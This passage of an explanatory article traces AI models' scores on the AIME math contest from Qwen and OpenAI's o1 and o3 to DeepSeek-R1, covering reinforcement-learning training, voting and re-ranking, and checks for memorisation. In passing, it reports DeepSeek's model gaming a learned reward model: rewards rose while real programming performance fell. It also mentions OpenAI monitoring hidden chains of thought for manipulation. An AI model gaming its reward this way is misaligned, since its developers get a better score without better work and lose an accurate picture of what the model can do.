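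Code helped DeepSeekCoder 2.5 much more. It solved 18.8% of the problems when it wrote one program per problem, and 23.6% when it wrote a short program for each step. Yang and colleagues, who saw similar gains, concluded that models often reasoned soundly and then made errors in calculation. That probably explains part of the improvement, but a program can also replace the reasoning by searching through every case.

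### Choosing answers with a scorer

The scoring function used for re-ranking is usually called a reward model. To train the one for Qwen2-Math, Alibaba's researchers collected 206,000 problems with six sampled solutions each, and marked each solution as correct or incorrect by its final answer. For each pair of a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem, the training minimised the loss

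−log σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

r₁ is the score of the correct solution and r₂ the score of the incorrect one. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal and about 0.05 when the correct solution leads by 3. Training therefore pushes the scores of correct solutions above those of incorrect ones.

Re-ranking 256 samples raised Qwen2-Math-72B's score to 11 out of 30, or 5.5 out of 15, slightly more than the median student solved in 2024 with one attempt. Re-ranking works only if the right answer appears in at least one sample, and a larger set contains more wrong solutions that the scorer rates highly. Qwen2.5-Math-72B solved 13 problems whether the scorer ranked 64 samples or 256.

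Combining the methods gave much higher scores. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a fairly small model that Alibaba released in September 2024, the same month as o1, solved five of 30 problems without code or extra samples. It solved six when it could run code, and 21 (70%) when the scorer also chose among 64 attempts. The 21 was the best result from a long list of combinations on one exam, and the 72-billion-parameter version solved only 18 under the same conditions, so luck probably helped the smaller model.

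Alibaba's researchers were already using reinforcement learning, in which a model generates solutions and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Part of the reward came from a program that compared each solution's final answer with the correct one. But they trained the models on sequences of about 4,000 tokens, just over a third of what o1 used on an average AIME problem.

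## September to December 2024: OpenAI's o1 and the o3 preview

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released two models, o1-preview and o1-mini, and published the scores of a third, o1, which it was still developing. All three are reasoning models, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. On the 2024 AIME, o1 averaged 74.4% with one answer per problem, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o.

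### The scores, and who could use the models

| Model | Available to users from | One answer (pass@1) | Vote among 64 answers | Re-ranking of 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9.3% | 13.4% | – |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 44.6% | 56.7% | – |
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 70.0% | – | – |
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | 74.4% | 83.3% | 93% |

The dashes mark scores that OpenAI did not publish. Its launch material made it easy to confuse o1-preview with o1. *Introducing OpenAI o1-preview* (OpenAI, 2024), the announcement for ordinary users, compared 13% for GPT-4o with 83% for "the reasoning model". The 83% was o1's score, and users would not get o1 for another 12 weeks. Both figures match the scores from voting among 64 answers, though the announcement did not mention voting.

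ChatGPT subscribers got o1-preview that day, with a limit of 30 messages a week. It solved an average of 6.7 out of 15 problems in a single attempt. The 2010 score counts, with and without a correction for the higher mean in 2024, would place o1-preview between the 65th and 71st percentiles of students who took the exam.

Among the models people could use, o1-mini scored highest. In its announcement of the model, OpenAI (2024) described it as smaller than o1 and 80% cheaper than o1-preview. OpenAI focused the model's early training on science and mathematics, then put it through the same reinforcement learning process as o1. OpenAI did not disclose how much reinforcement learning o1-preview had received, so it is unclear why the cheaper model did so much better. The software developer Willison, in *32 posts tagged “inference-scaling”*, quotes Jason Wei, a researcher at OpenAI, who said that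 evening that he found it "hard to believe" that a small model could score above 60% on the AIME.

OpenAI released o1 to paying ChatGPT users on 5 December, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches full o1 model with 34% reduced error rate* (2024). Developers began to get access to a slightly newer version on 17 December. *OpenAI o1 and new tools for developers* (OpenAI, 2024) gave this version a pass@1 score of 79.2% on the 2024 exam. In September, OpenAI had reported a score of 11.2 problems out of 15 for o1, or about 75%, which would have put it between the 93rd and 96th percentiles of students. The December announcement also listed o1-preview at 42.0%, down from 44.6% in September, without an explanation. The changes in both models' scores are small for a 30-problem test.

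Subscribers to a new $200-a-month plan also had access to o1 pro mode, which uses more computation on each answer. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that it solved 86% of the problems.

### What OpenAI kept to itself

OpenAI published several complete chains of thought by o1-preview as examples, but in ordinary use it hid the chain of thought and showed a model-written summary instead. Its reasons included competitive advantage and wanting to monitor the raw reasoning for signs of manipulation, which meant not training that reasoning to be suitable for users to see. Users who gave o1 an AIME problem could therefore check the answer but not the full working, so they could not tell whether the model had derived the answer soundly or relied on a pattern that happened to give it.

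OpenAI did not disclose the models' sizes, the reinforcement learning algorithm or the training problems. The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024), the company's safety report on o1, described the training data only in general terms, as a mixture of public, licensed and in-house material that included "reasoning data". Outsiders had no detailed account of how to train a comparable model until the Chinese company DeepSeek published one in January 2025.

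The general idea was clear, though. Ordinary training teaches a model to imitate text one token at a time. Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability* explained that if the training text contains "2+2=4", imitation penalises "two and two make four" about as much as "2+2=5". Reinforcement learning can instead reward any working that ends in the right answer. It also exposes the model to its own mistakes and so gives it a chance to learn how to recover from them, which a model rarely sees done when it only imitates correct solutions.

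### Two charts without numbers

The September announcement included two scatter plots of o1's pass@1 accuracy on the AIME. One plots accuracy against the computation used in reinforcement learning, and the other against test-time compute, the computation used to answer the questions. Both plots have a logarithmic compute axis, and the points lie close to a rising straight line, so each doubling of compute raised accuracy by roughly the same amount.

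OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, but the philosopher Toby Ord could still tell that each covers a range of about a hundredfold. Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, estimates that accuracy rises from roughly 20% to 80% across the test-time plot, and from about 33% to 66% across the training plot. A straight line on such a chart has the form

S = a + b log₁₀ C

where S is the score in percentage points, C is the compute, and b is the number of points gained for each tenfold increase in compute. Ord's readings give b = 30 for test-time compute and about 16.5 for training compute. To gain one more point, OpenAI had to multiply the compute by 10^(1/b). That means about 8% more test-time compute, or 15% more training compute.

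These percentages compound, so each additional point costs more than the last. Suppose a score of 20% costs $1 per problem. At 30 points per tenfold increase, a score of 50% costs $10 per problem and a score of 80% costs $100. One more point then costs about 8 cents per problem at 20% and $8 at 80%. To solve one more problem out of 15, the model needs about 1.7 times as much test-time compute, whatever its starting score.

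The line can't go on forever, because at this slope the score would pass 100% within another fivefold increase. Ord interprets the straight part as the middle of an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends.

Without numbers on the axes, nobody outside OpenAI could work out how much compute an answer used. The test-time plot could run from 100 tokens to 10,000, or from 10,000 to a million. Readers therefore can't use the plots to compare o1 with another model at equal compute, or to work out whether an extra dollar was better spent on training or on answering. OpenAI also did not explain how it made the model work for longer or shorter, so other researchers could not try to reproduce a particular data point.

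Ord's earlier essay *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 2025) raised a further doubt. Other researchers had run older models up to thousands of times per problem on programming and mathematics tests, counting a problem as solved if any attempt was right. Their results also formed nearly straight lines between about 20% and 80%, so the shape of o1's line doesn't prove that o1 uses compute better than brute force does. Ord guessed that it does, but thought OpenAI's data gave little evidence either way.

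The vertical axis shows pass@1, which does count in o1's favour. A model taking the AIME has no answer key to identify which of its attempts is right, so extra computation raises its pass@1 score only if the model also chooses the right answer. Taking a vote among GPT-4o's answers is a fairer example of brute force without an answer key, and it raised the score by about four points using 64 times the compute.

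By Ord's estimate, ten times as much reinforcement learning raised the score about as much as three times as much test-time compute, but the developer pays for training once and for longer answers every time someone uses the model. Ord also thinks reinforcement learning added only roughly 1% to the total cost of training the first reasoning models. The trend seems to have held for a while. Ord reads a later OpenAI chart, from the launch of o3, as a rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training compute, which is nearly the same slope. According to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?*, the last tenfold step on that chart is from o1 to o3, and the axis most likely shows reinforcement learning compute alone.

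### How much came from training and how much from sampling

With one answer per problem, o1 scored 65 percentage points higher than GPT-4o, a difference of almost ten problems out of 15. Compared with o1's single-answer score, a vote among 64 answers added 9 points, and re-ranking 1,000 answers added about 19. o1 therefore achieved more than three quarters of the gain from GPT-4o's 9.3% to the headline 93% with one answer per problem.

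In Vals AI's runs, though, a single sample from o1 was more than eight times as long as one from GPT-4o. The 65-point difference comes from both new training and much longer reasoning. Ord argues that the longer reasoning contributed more in the first reasoning models. In the example he analysed, reinforcement learning gave a noticeable boost at a fixed length, and chains of thought about 30 times longer gave a much larger one.

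Sixty-four answers from GPT-4o used about 83,000 tokens per problem, more than seven times o1's average for one answer, yet the vote among them scored only 13.4%. The comparison is rough because OpenAI ran o1 at its maximum setting, which may have produced longer answers than Vals AI saw. Even so, the number of tokens alone can't easily explain the gap between GPT-4o's 13.4% and o1's 74.4%. Reinforcement learning seems to have taught o1 to use a long chain of thought productively, such as by noticing an error and trying another method.

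Training also changed what voting could do. GPT-4o had few problems that it solved only some of the time, which are the ones a vote can rescue, and o1 seems to have had more. Suppose that o1 had a 99% chance on 19 of the 30 problems, a 50% chance on six, and a 10% chance on the remaining five. Its pass@1 would be

(19 × 0.99 + 6 × 0.50 + 5 × 0.10) / 30 ≈ 74.4%

A vote among 64 answers gets all six of the problems that the model solved half the time right if the wrong answers to them are scattered. It gets the last five wrong if some wrong answer to each is more common than the right one. The vote then scores 25 out of 30, or 83.3%. Nearly all of the nine-point gain comes from the six problems. The chances used here are hypothetical, but both totals match OpenAI's figures for o1.

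There is some independent evidence that o1 solved certain problems on some attempts but not others. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pro*, the December announcement of the $200 plan, used a stricter measure that counts a problem as solved only if the model gets it right in all four of four attempts. *Higher Reasoning*, a DeepLearning.AI news item, gives 67% for o1 and 80% for pro mode on a measure of this kind. It doesn't name the exam, but the figures correspond to 20 and 24 problems out of 30, as AIME scores would. If they are AIME scores, o1 solved about 20 problems in all four attempts, while its average score that month was close to 24.

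The gain from voting should therefore be small for a weak model, larger for a mid-level one, and small again for a model that is nearly always right. OpenAI's scores fit this pattern, though they cover only three models. Voting added 4 points for GPT-4o, 12 for o1-preview and 9 for o1.

Re-ranking can solve more problems than a vote. In the invented example, 1,000 samples would include about 100 correct solutions to each of the five hardest problems, and the scoring function would only have to rate one of them highest. OpenAI's 93% corresponds to about 28 problems out of 30, three more than the vote solved. The company did not describe how it trained the scoring function or report results from using it with o1-preview or GPT-4o. Alibaba's results with its small mathematics model suggest that a good scorer can raise scores a lot. The 93% is best read as the score of a system built around o1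 that used 1,000 times as many samples as the 74.4% result.

### The o3 preview

OpenAI previewed its next reasoning model, o3, in a livestream on 20 December 2024. Mark Chen, who led research at OpenAI, said o3 scored 96.7% on the 2024 exam, or 29 of 30 problems. He added that the model "often just misses one question", according to the transcript in Coconote's *AI Frontier Models and Safety Testing*. The public could not use o3 yet, but OpenAI invited outside safety researchers to apply for early access and planned to release the model soon after the end of January.

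The presenters did not say how many answers o3 had produced for each AIME problem. They mentioned "aggressive" test-time settings for a programming contest site and for FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but gave no setting for the AIME. The scores shown for the earlier models strongly suggest that o3's score came from a vote among 64 answers. Willison (2024), in *Live blog*, recorded the slide's AIME scores as 56.7% for o1-preview, 83.3% for o1 and 96.7% for o3. The first two exactly match the September scores for such a vote. A chart of science questions on the same slide shows 78.3% for o1-preview and 78.0% for o1, which also match the September votes.

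So the 96.7% is probably a vote too. It also equals exactly 29 of 30 problems. A single vote on 30 problems must give a whole number correct, while an average over many samples usually would not. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024), a newsletter article published the same day, pointed out that readers often missed OpenAI's convention for these charts, in which solid bars show pass@1 and shaded regions show the vote. OpenAI (2025) again used shading for votes among 64 samples six weeks later, in its o3-mini announcement. However, OpenAI did not confirm in the livestream how many samples were behind o3's AIME score, and it gave no single-answer score to compare with o1's 74.4% or 79.2%.

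OpenAI was more open about o3's run on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that, at OpenAI's direction, o3 produced either six or 1,024 samples for each puzzle. Interconnects calculated from ARC Prize's token counts that each sample was about 55,000 tokens long, five times o1's average on AIME problems in Vals AI's runs. These puzzles may need longer working than AIME problems, so the figure is only a rough guide to how much computation the AIME run used.

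If both scores come from voting among multiple attempts at each problem, o3 solved four more problems than o1 on the same exam. This is weaker evidence of improvement than it may seem, because if the two models were equally good and disagreed on exactly four problems, o3 would be the one to solve all four by luck one time in 16. The 95% Wilson interval for o3's 29 correct answers out of 30 runs from about 83% to 99%, and the problems had been public for ten months. A student with the equivalent score of 14.5 out of 15 would be above the 99.5th percentile, but students can't choose their answers by voting among multiple attempts.

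### Enthusiasm and doubt

Soon after the September launch, Understanding AI called o1-preview the biggest jump in reasoning since the original GPT-4. In one of its tests, models had to track marbles as people moved them between jars. GPT-4o could follow about 50 moves but got confused at 70, while o1-preview and o1-mini could follow up to 200. This is roughly what one would expect if the new models made about a quarter as many errors per step, which would also help with long AIME calculations.

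o1-preview did not outperform GPT-4o on every task. In a chess position where a pawn could take the queen, GPT-4o found the capture, but o1-preview suggested an illegal move. Both models failed to find a legal route through a grid of streets with some roads closed. Understanding AI warned against taking success on self-contained puzzles as a sign that a model could handle ordinary work, where much of the relevant information is missing from the question.

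People also disagreed about how o1 worked. Many believed that it explored a tree of possible solutions and used a separate program to choose among the branches. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (2024) blamed OpenAI's launch communications for this belief and argued that o1 wrote one long chain of thought. The newsletter kept this view after the o3 preview and found no evidence that o3 used tree search either. If this is right, o1's 74.4% came from one model writing one solution, which makes the score more comparable to a student's.

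The reaction to o3 was stronger. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the models began the "next phase" of AI, a remark that Goldman (2024) called immodest in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s new o3 ‘reasoning’ models begin the ‘next phase’*. According to Interconnects, o3 was as influential a step as GPT-4 and more surprising than o1. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI o3 Model Is a Message From the Future* concluded from the AIME score that the exam was now too easy to measure the model's ability. o3 had missed only one problem, which left little room for the exam to show further improvement.

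Ord was more sceptical and objected to comparisons that ignored cost. On ARC-AGI, the expensive version of o3 used more than 1,000 times as much test-time compute as the cheapest version of o1, so he considered the difference in their scores weak evidence of rapid progress. Ord (2025) noted in April that the estimated cost of the cheaper o3 setting had since risen from $20 to $200 per puzzle. His objection also applies to the AIME score, for which OpenAI published no cost.

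## January 2025: how DeepSeek-R1's published training raised the score

In January 2025 DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that did about as well as o1 on the AIME, and explained how it had trained the model. R1 averaged 79.8% on the 2024 exam with one answer per problem, equivalent to 12.0 problems out of 15. The December version of o1 averaged 79.2%, less than a fifth of a problem lower on a 30-problem test. Based on the 2010 score counts, with and without a correction for the higher mean in 2024, R1's score would fall between the 96th and 98th percentiles of students who took the exam.

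DeepSeek let anyone download R1 and described its methods in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). That September, Guo, Yang and colleagues published a revised version in *Nature*, titled *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). Its supplement adds details of the training data, the costs and several failed experiments. A researcher interviewed for Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* called the model "quite influential."

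### R1-Zero's starting point

DeepSeek trained two models, R1-Zero and R1. It trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone, but also fine-tuned R1 on examples in several rounds. R1-Zero therefore gives clearer evidence of how reinforcement learning affects AIME scores.

DeepSeek-R1 began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model, meaning it had only learned to predict the next token of existing text. DeepSeek had trained V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token.

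The researchers put every training question into the same short template. The template describes a conversation in which a user asks a question and an assistant reasons through it and then answers, with tags around the reasoning and the answer. DeepSeek deliberately left out advice such as checking the work or trying a second method, to see which habits the model would develop in training.

The supplement lists about 80,000 reasoning questions for reinforcement learning, including 26,000 in mathematics, with the rest in science, programming and logic. The mathematics questions range from regional contests to international olympiads, and each answer is a number, an expression or an equation.

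### One round of training

For each question, the model writes a group of answers. When DeepSeek applied the method to a smaller model, each update used 16 answers to each of 32 questions. A program compares each final answer with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Training on rewards that a program can check is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. R1-Zero also got a reward for putting its reasoning between the right tags.

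A reward of 1 means more on a question that the model usually gets wrong. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization, takes this into account by comparing each answer with the others in its group. The result is the answer's advantage:

A = (r − m) / s

where r is the answer's reward, m is the mean reward in the group and s is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct answer therefore has an advantage of

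(1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ 1.73

and each wrong answer has an advantage of

(0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

Training makes the two correct answers more likely and the six wrong ones less likely. The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so each answer with the rarer outcome gets an advantage of larger magnitude.

| Correct answers out of eight | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
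|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the correctness of its answers to that question. (The standard deviation is also zero, so programmers add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.)

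Most of the learning therefore comes from questions of medium difficulty. If the model has a 1% chance of solving a question, only about 15% of groups of 16 answers contain a correct one. If the chance is 15.6%, the base model's average on the 2024 AIME, 93% of groups do. As the model improves, it occasionally solves some of the questions that were too hard for it before, and it can begin to learn from those as well.

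The last step is to change the model's parameters. Let ρ be the probability of an answer under the updated model, divided by its probability when the model wrote it. For each answer, training tries to increase

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

The clip function keeps ρ within a narrow band around 1. If ε is 0.2, for example, training gains nothing from raising a correct answer's probability by more than 20% in one round, or from lowering a wrong answer's by more than 20%. This prevents a few lucky answers from changing the model too much. A separate penalty helps keep the model close to a reference copy, which the researchers periodically replaced with the latest version. The model then writes new answers and the process repeats.

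Each answer has a single advantage, which applies to everything in it. If the model makes a mistake, corrects it and reaches the right answer, training reinforces the whole sequence, including the words that introduced the correction. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, normally trains a second model of similar size to predict the final reward from a partly written answer. According to the supplement, such predictions are hard for long chains of thought because the model may later retract what it wrote at the start.

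### How the score rose

R1-Zero's average on the 2024 AIME started at 15.6%, or 2.3 problems out of 15, in both versions of the paper. *DeepSeek-R1* gives a final score of 71.0%, or 10.7 problems, while Guo and colleagues give 77.9%, or 11.7.

R1-Zero's scores on MATH and two programming tests are identical in the two versions, which suggests that longer training did not cause the difference in its AIME score. DeepSeek may have tested the same model again under different conditions, such as a higher limit on answer length. Chance is an unlikely explanation because DeepSeek sampled 64 answers per AIME problem, according to the supplement. The average of that many answers should vary by only about one percentage point between repeated tests on the same problems.

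R1-Zero scored 86.7% (26 of 30 problems) in both versions when a vote among its answers decided the final one. That is one more problem than o1 solved with a vote in September 2024.

The supplement compares these scores with an average of 37.8% for human participants, which matches the students' means on the two 2024 papers. R1-Zero scored less than half the human average at the start of training and about twice that average at the end.

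Its answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although DeepSeek gave no reward for length. The researchers found that words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common in the model's working. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000. In one example from partway through training, the model squares both sides of an equation twice, reaches a fourth-degree polynomial, writes "Wait, wait" and starts again from the original equation.

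R1-Zero improved most on the hardest MATH problems. Its accuracy quickly reached 90–95% on the three easiest of the five difficulty levels, while on the hardest it rose from about 55% to 90%. This is consistent with how advantages work, since a question stops contributing to training once the model almost always solves it.

R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 512 graphics processors about 198 hours. DeepSeek estimates that this cost $202,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per processor-hour and excluding the training of the base model.

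DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations of a solution, but could not make it work well at scale. R1-Zero scored about as high as o1 on this exam without tree search, though this doesn't establish how OpenAI trained o1.

### What R1's extra stages added

R1-Zero's written reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To fix this, DeepSeek went back to the base model and fine-tuned it on a few thousand readable examples of long reasoning. Many of these were correct R1-Zero solutions that another model and human annotators had rewritten. DeepSeek then ran reinforcement learning again, with an extra reward for staying in one language.

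Guo and colleagues next collected about 600,000 reasoning examples, largely by sampling several solutions to each question from the new model and keeping the correct ones. They added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other tasks, and fine-tuned the base model on the whole set. They finished with a round of reinforcement learning on reasoning and general helpfulness. They report the AIME score after each stage.

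| Model | Latest stage of training | 2024 AIME, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning alone | 77.9% |
| R1 Dev1 | Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples | 59.0% |
| R1 Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning questions | 74.0% |
| R1 Dev3 | Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples | 78.1% |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general tasks | 79.8% |

The extra stages raised the AIME score by only 1.9 points, or about half a problem out of 30. The gain looked much larger, at 8.8 points, with the January figure for R1-Zero. On a Chinese high school olympiad, R1 scored lower than R1-Zero, with 78.8% against 88.1%. The main benefits were on other tests, such as AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's replies. The score on that test rose from 24.7% to 87.6%.

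R1's solutions also improved much smaller models. DeepSeek fine-tuned several on the same 800,000 examples, a technique called distillation. A version of Alibaba's Qwen with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME after this training, compared with 47.0% for a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning instead. A distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9%, three times GPT-4o's score.

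### Why contest problems suit this training

A program can grade an AIME answer objectively and almost instantly. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* contrasts this with training a chatbot to write text that people like, where the reward depends on their preferences.

Subjective tasks usually need a learned reward model, and a language model can learn to score higher on it without doing the task better. DeepSeek saw this with its reward model for helpfulness, when rewards rose during training while performance on programming contests fell. A program that compares two numbers is harder to exploit this way, so DeepSeek used no learned reward model for R1-Zero.

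Three-digit answers are also hard to guess. If a model guesses blindly 16 times on a question with four choices, it will be right about four times, and training will reinforce the worthless reasoning in those four answers. With 1,000 possible answers, there is a 98% chance that all 16 guesses are wrong. DeepSeek also included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, so training can evidently work despite some lucky guesses, but a correct contest answer is better evidence of sound reasoning.

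The range of difficulty in contest problems also helps, because at almost any stage of training a model will solve some of them only part of the time.

The main drawback is that the reward, like the AIME's own grading, does not depend on the working. DeepSeek left proofs out of the training questions because it is hard to check whether they are correct. The training therefore matches the AIME closely but is a weaker match for the proof-based olympiads that follow it.

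DeepSeek also used the AIME as its main validation set, the test developers check while deciding how to train a model. This could slightly inflate R1's score on the 2024 exam, even if none of the exam's problems were in the training data. R1 scored 75% on the 2025 exam, which students took after the model's release.

### New ability or better sampling

Researchers disagree about what this kind of training does. Some think it teaches a model to solve problems it could not solve before, while others think the base model could already solve them occasionally and training makes it do so more often.

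DeepSeek's explanation is close to the second view. Guo and colleagues write that base models already have "substantial potential" for complex reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computation can unlock it. According to the supplement, DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on a large amount of mathematics and code, as well as web pages containing answers written by OpenAI's models. Some of R1-Zero's behavior may therefore have come from that text.

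Copying from o1 can't be the whole explanation, though. DeepSeek also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released a month before o1. The resulting model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. In DeepSeek's earlier tests, a general model of about that size had made no meaningful gains on the AIME. Its answers became longer and repetitive, but not more accurate. Starting with a model that is already strong at mathematics seems to matter a great deal.

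*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared several base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, using pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k answers is right. With one answer per problem, the trained models did much better, in some cases by nearly 30 points on the 2024 AIME. With dozens or hundreds of answers, the base models caught up and then overtook them. The base model could also solve nearly all the AIME problems that its trained version could solve.

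Because lucky guesses can inflate this measure, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to AIME problems that the models solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had solved seven of these. One case was ambiguous, and five of the other six had at least one sound solution. The trained model had solved six, four of them soundly. The sample is tiny, but it is evidence that the base model's successes were not just guesses.

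An experiment from October 2026 shows how small the changes from training can be. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a Qwen base model with four billion parameters on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Reinforcement learning raised its average score from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then had the base model write the solutions, but compared the two models' most likely next tokens at each step and used the trained model's token wherever they differed.

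Replacing only about 4% of the tokens in this way raised the score to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training. The 95% interval for that share is wide, from 77% to 109%. Forcing the untrained model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% of the gain by itself.

These results suggest that the base model could already carry out most of the steps in a solution. The trained model added a small number of choices that the base model would usually not have made, and each one changed the rest of the solution. The results don't support the simplest version of the sampling view, in which training only makes the base model's most likely answers more common. The researchers tested this directly with a sampling method that favours those answers, and it brought no consistent improvement on the AIME.

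The best AIME evidence for new ability comes from a modified form of the training. A group of answers that are all wrong produces no learning signal, so Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for problems at the edge of each model's ability by giving five models up to 256 attempts at each training problem. In each of three rounds, they fine-tuned the model on a stronger model's solutions to 20 of these problems, then ran ordinary reinforcement learning.

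Across the 2024 and 2025 AIME and a set of MATH problems, this method raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The method made more problems solvable, but the comparison also supports the sampling view of ordinary training. The new solutions may have depended on the stronger model's examples, and Yue and colleagues had already found that distillation can enable a model to solve new problems.

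Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities by making the model more reliable at simple steps it can already do sometimes. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the problem about once in 1,000 attempts, so in a test of 256 attempts it will probably fail every time and appear unable to solve the problem. If training raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model will solve the problem 35% of the time without having learned any new kind of step.

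The distinction matters little for a pass@1 score on the AIME, but more for how far the method can go. The main experiments in this dispute used models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, so their results may not apply to one as large as R1. But R1 also failed all 64 attempts at three of the 30 problems on the 2024 exam, and training problems that hard would have given it almost nothing to learn from.

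## February to May 2025: a new exam and checks for memorisation and noise

Students took the 2025 AIME I on 6 February and the AIME II on 12 February. By then OpenAI had released o1 and the smaller o3-mini, and DeepSeek had released R1, so neither company could have trained these models on the new problems. The headline scores of o1 and R1 came from the 2024 exam, whose problems and solutions had been online for most of a year when those models appeared.

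### How *MathArena* tested the models

*MathArena* comes from researchers at ETH Zurich and at INSAIT, a research institute in Sofia. When a contest ends, they copy its problems into a standard format and check each one by hand for typing errors. They give every model each problem four times, so a score on the AIME is the share of 120 answers that are correct. They allow no voting and no code on this exam. They keep the settings that each developer recommends, because adjusting them to improve the score would amount to tuning the model on the test.

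A program first converts the boxed answer into a symbolic expression and compares it with the official one. This matters more for contests whose answers include fractions and square roots than for the AIME. The researchers also review the output by hand, using software that flags very short replies, answers the program couldn't read, and replies where it missed a correct answer that appears in the working. If a model's replies are often too short, the company hosting it may be cutting them off, so the researchers may rerun the model through a different host.

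A developer could still, in theory, update a model on its own servers between the exam and the researchers' test. The researchers think this is very unlikely, because they test within a few hours or days of the exam and developers need much longer to add new training data. They also mark every model released after a contest, since the model's training data might include the problems.

### Scores on the new problems

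The table lists *MathArena* results only for models that were available before the exam. "High", "medium" and "low" are settings that control how much reasoning a model does before it answers.

| Model | Released | 2025 AIME, pass@1 | Problems out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high) | January 2025 | 86.7% | 13.0 |
| o1 (medium) | December 2024 | 81.7% | 12.3 |
| o3-mini (medium) | January 2025 | 76.7% | 11.5 |
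| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 70.0% | 10.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | January 2025 | 60.0% | 9.0 |
| o3-mini (low) | January 2025 | 48.3% | 7.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | November 2024 | 33.3% | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 25.0% | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 11.7% | 1.8 |

GPT-4o's and o1's scores differ by 70 percentage points on problems that could not have been in either model's training data. OpenAI reported a 65-point difference on the 2024 exam. Memorised exam problems therefore can't be the main reason o1 scores so much higher than GPT-4o.

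By the 2010 score counts, with and without a correction for the higher mean in 2025, o3-mini on its high setting would rank between the 97th and 99th percentiles of students, o1 between the 95th and 98th, and R1 between the 88th and 94th. The o3-mini score is also above 84.4%, the *MathArena* figure for the top 1% of participants, but only by a third of a problem, and the margin of error for 30 problems at this level is about 12 percentage points.

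The Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), a harder contest held the same month, provides a second comparison. On its high setting, o3-mini scored 67.5%, again just above the top 1% of participants, at 66.8%. The scores of o1 and R1 fell much further, to 48.3% and 41.7%. On the AIME, o1 was less than three points below the top 1%, but on the HMMT it was 18.5 points below. The two contests attract different students, so the top 1% may not be equally strong in both.

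Raising o3-mini's effort setting from low to high, with no change in training, increased its score by almost six problems out of 15. The average cost of one run through a contest rose from $0.34 to $1.92, still less than a tenth of the $24 that o1 cost.

### Comparing the 2024 and 2025 exams

If models had memorised parts of the 2024 exam, they should do better on it than on the 2025 exam. A lower score on the 2025 exam isn't enough evidence of memorisation by itself, because that exam might be harder. *MathArena* used students' results to correct for any difference in difficulty.

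The researchers plotted each model's 2025 score on the horizontal axis against its 2024 score on the vertical axis, and added a line through matching quantiles of the human scores. The median student, for example, solved six problems in 2025 and five in 2024, so the line should pass through 40% for 2025 and 33% for 2024. A model that scores 40% on the 2025 exam should therefore score about 33% on the 2024 exam. If it scores 50% on the 2024 exam, it is 17 points above the line, and the researchers suspect contamination.

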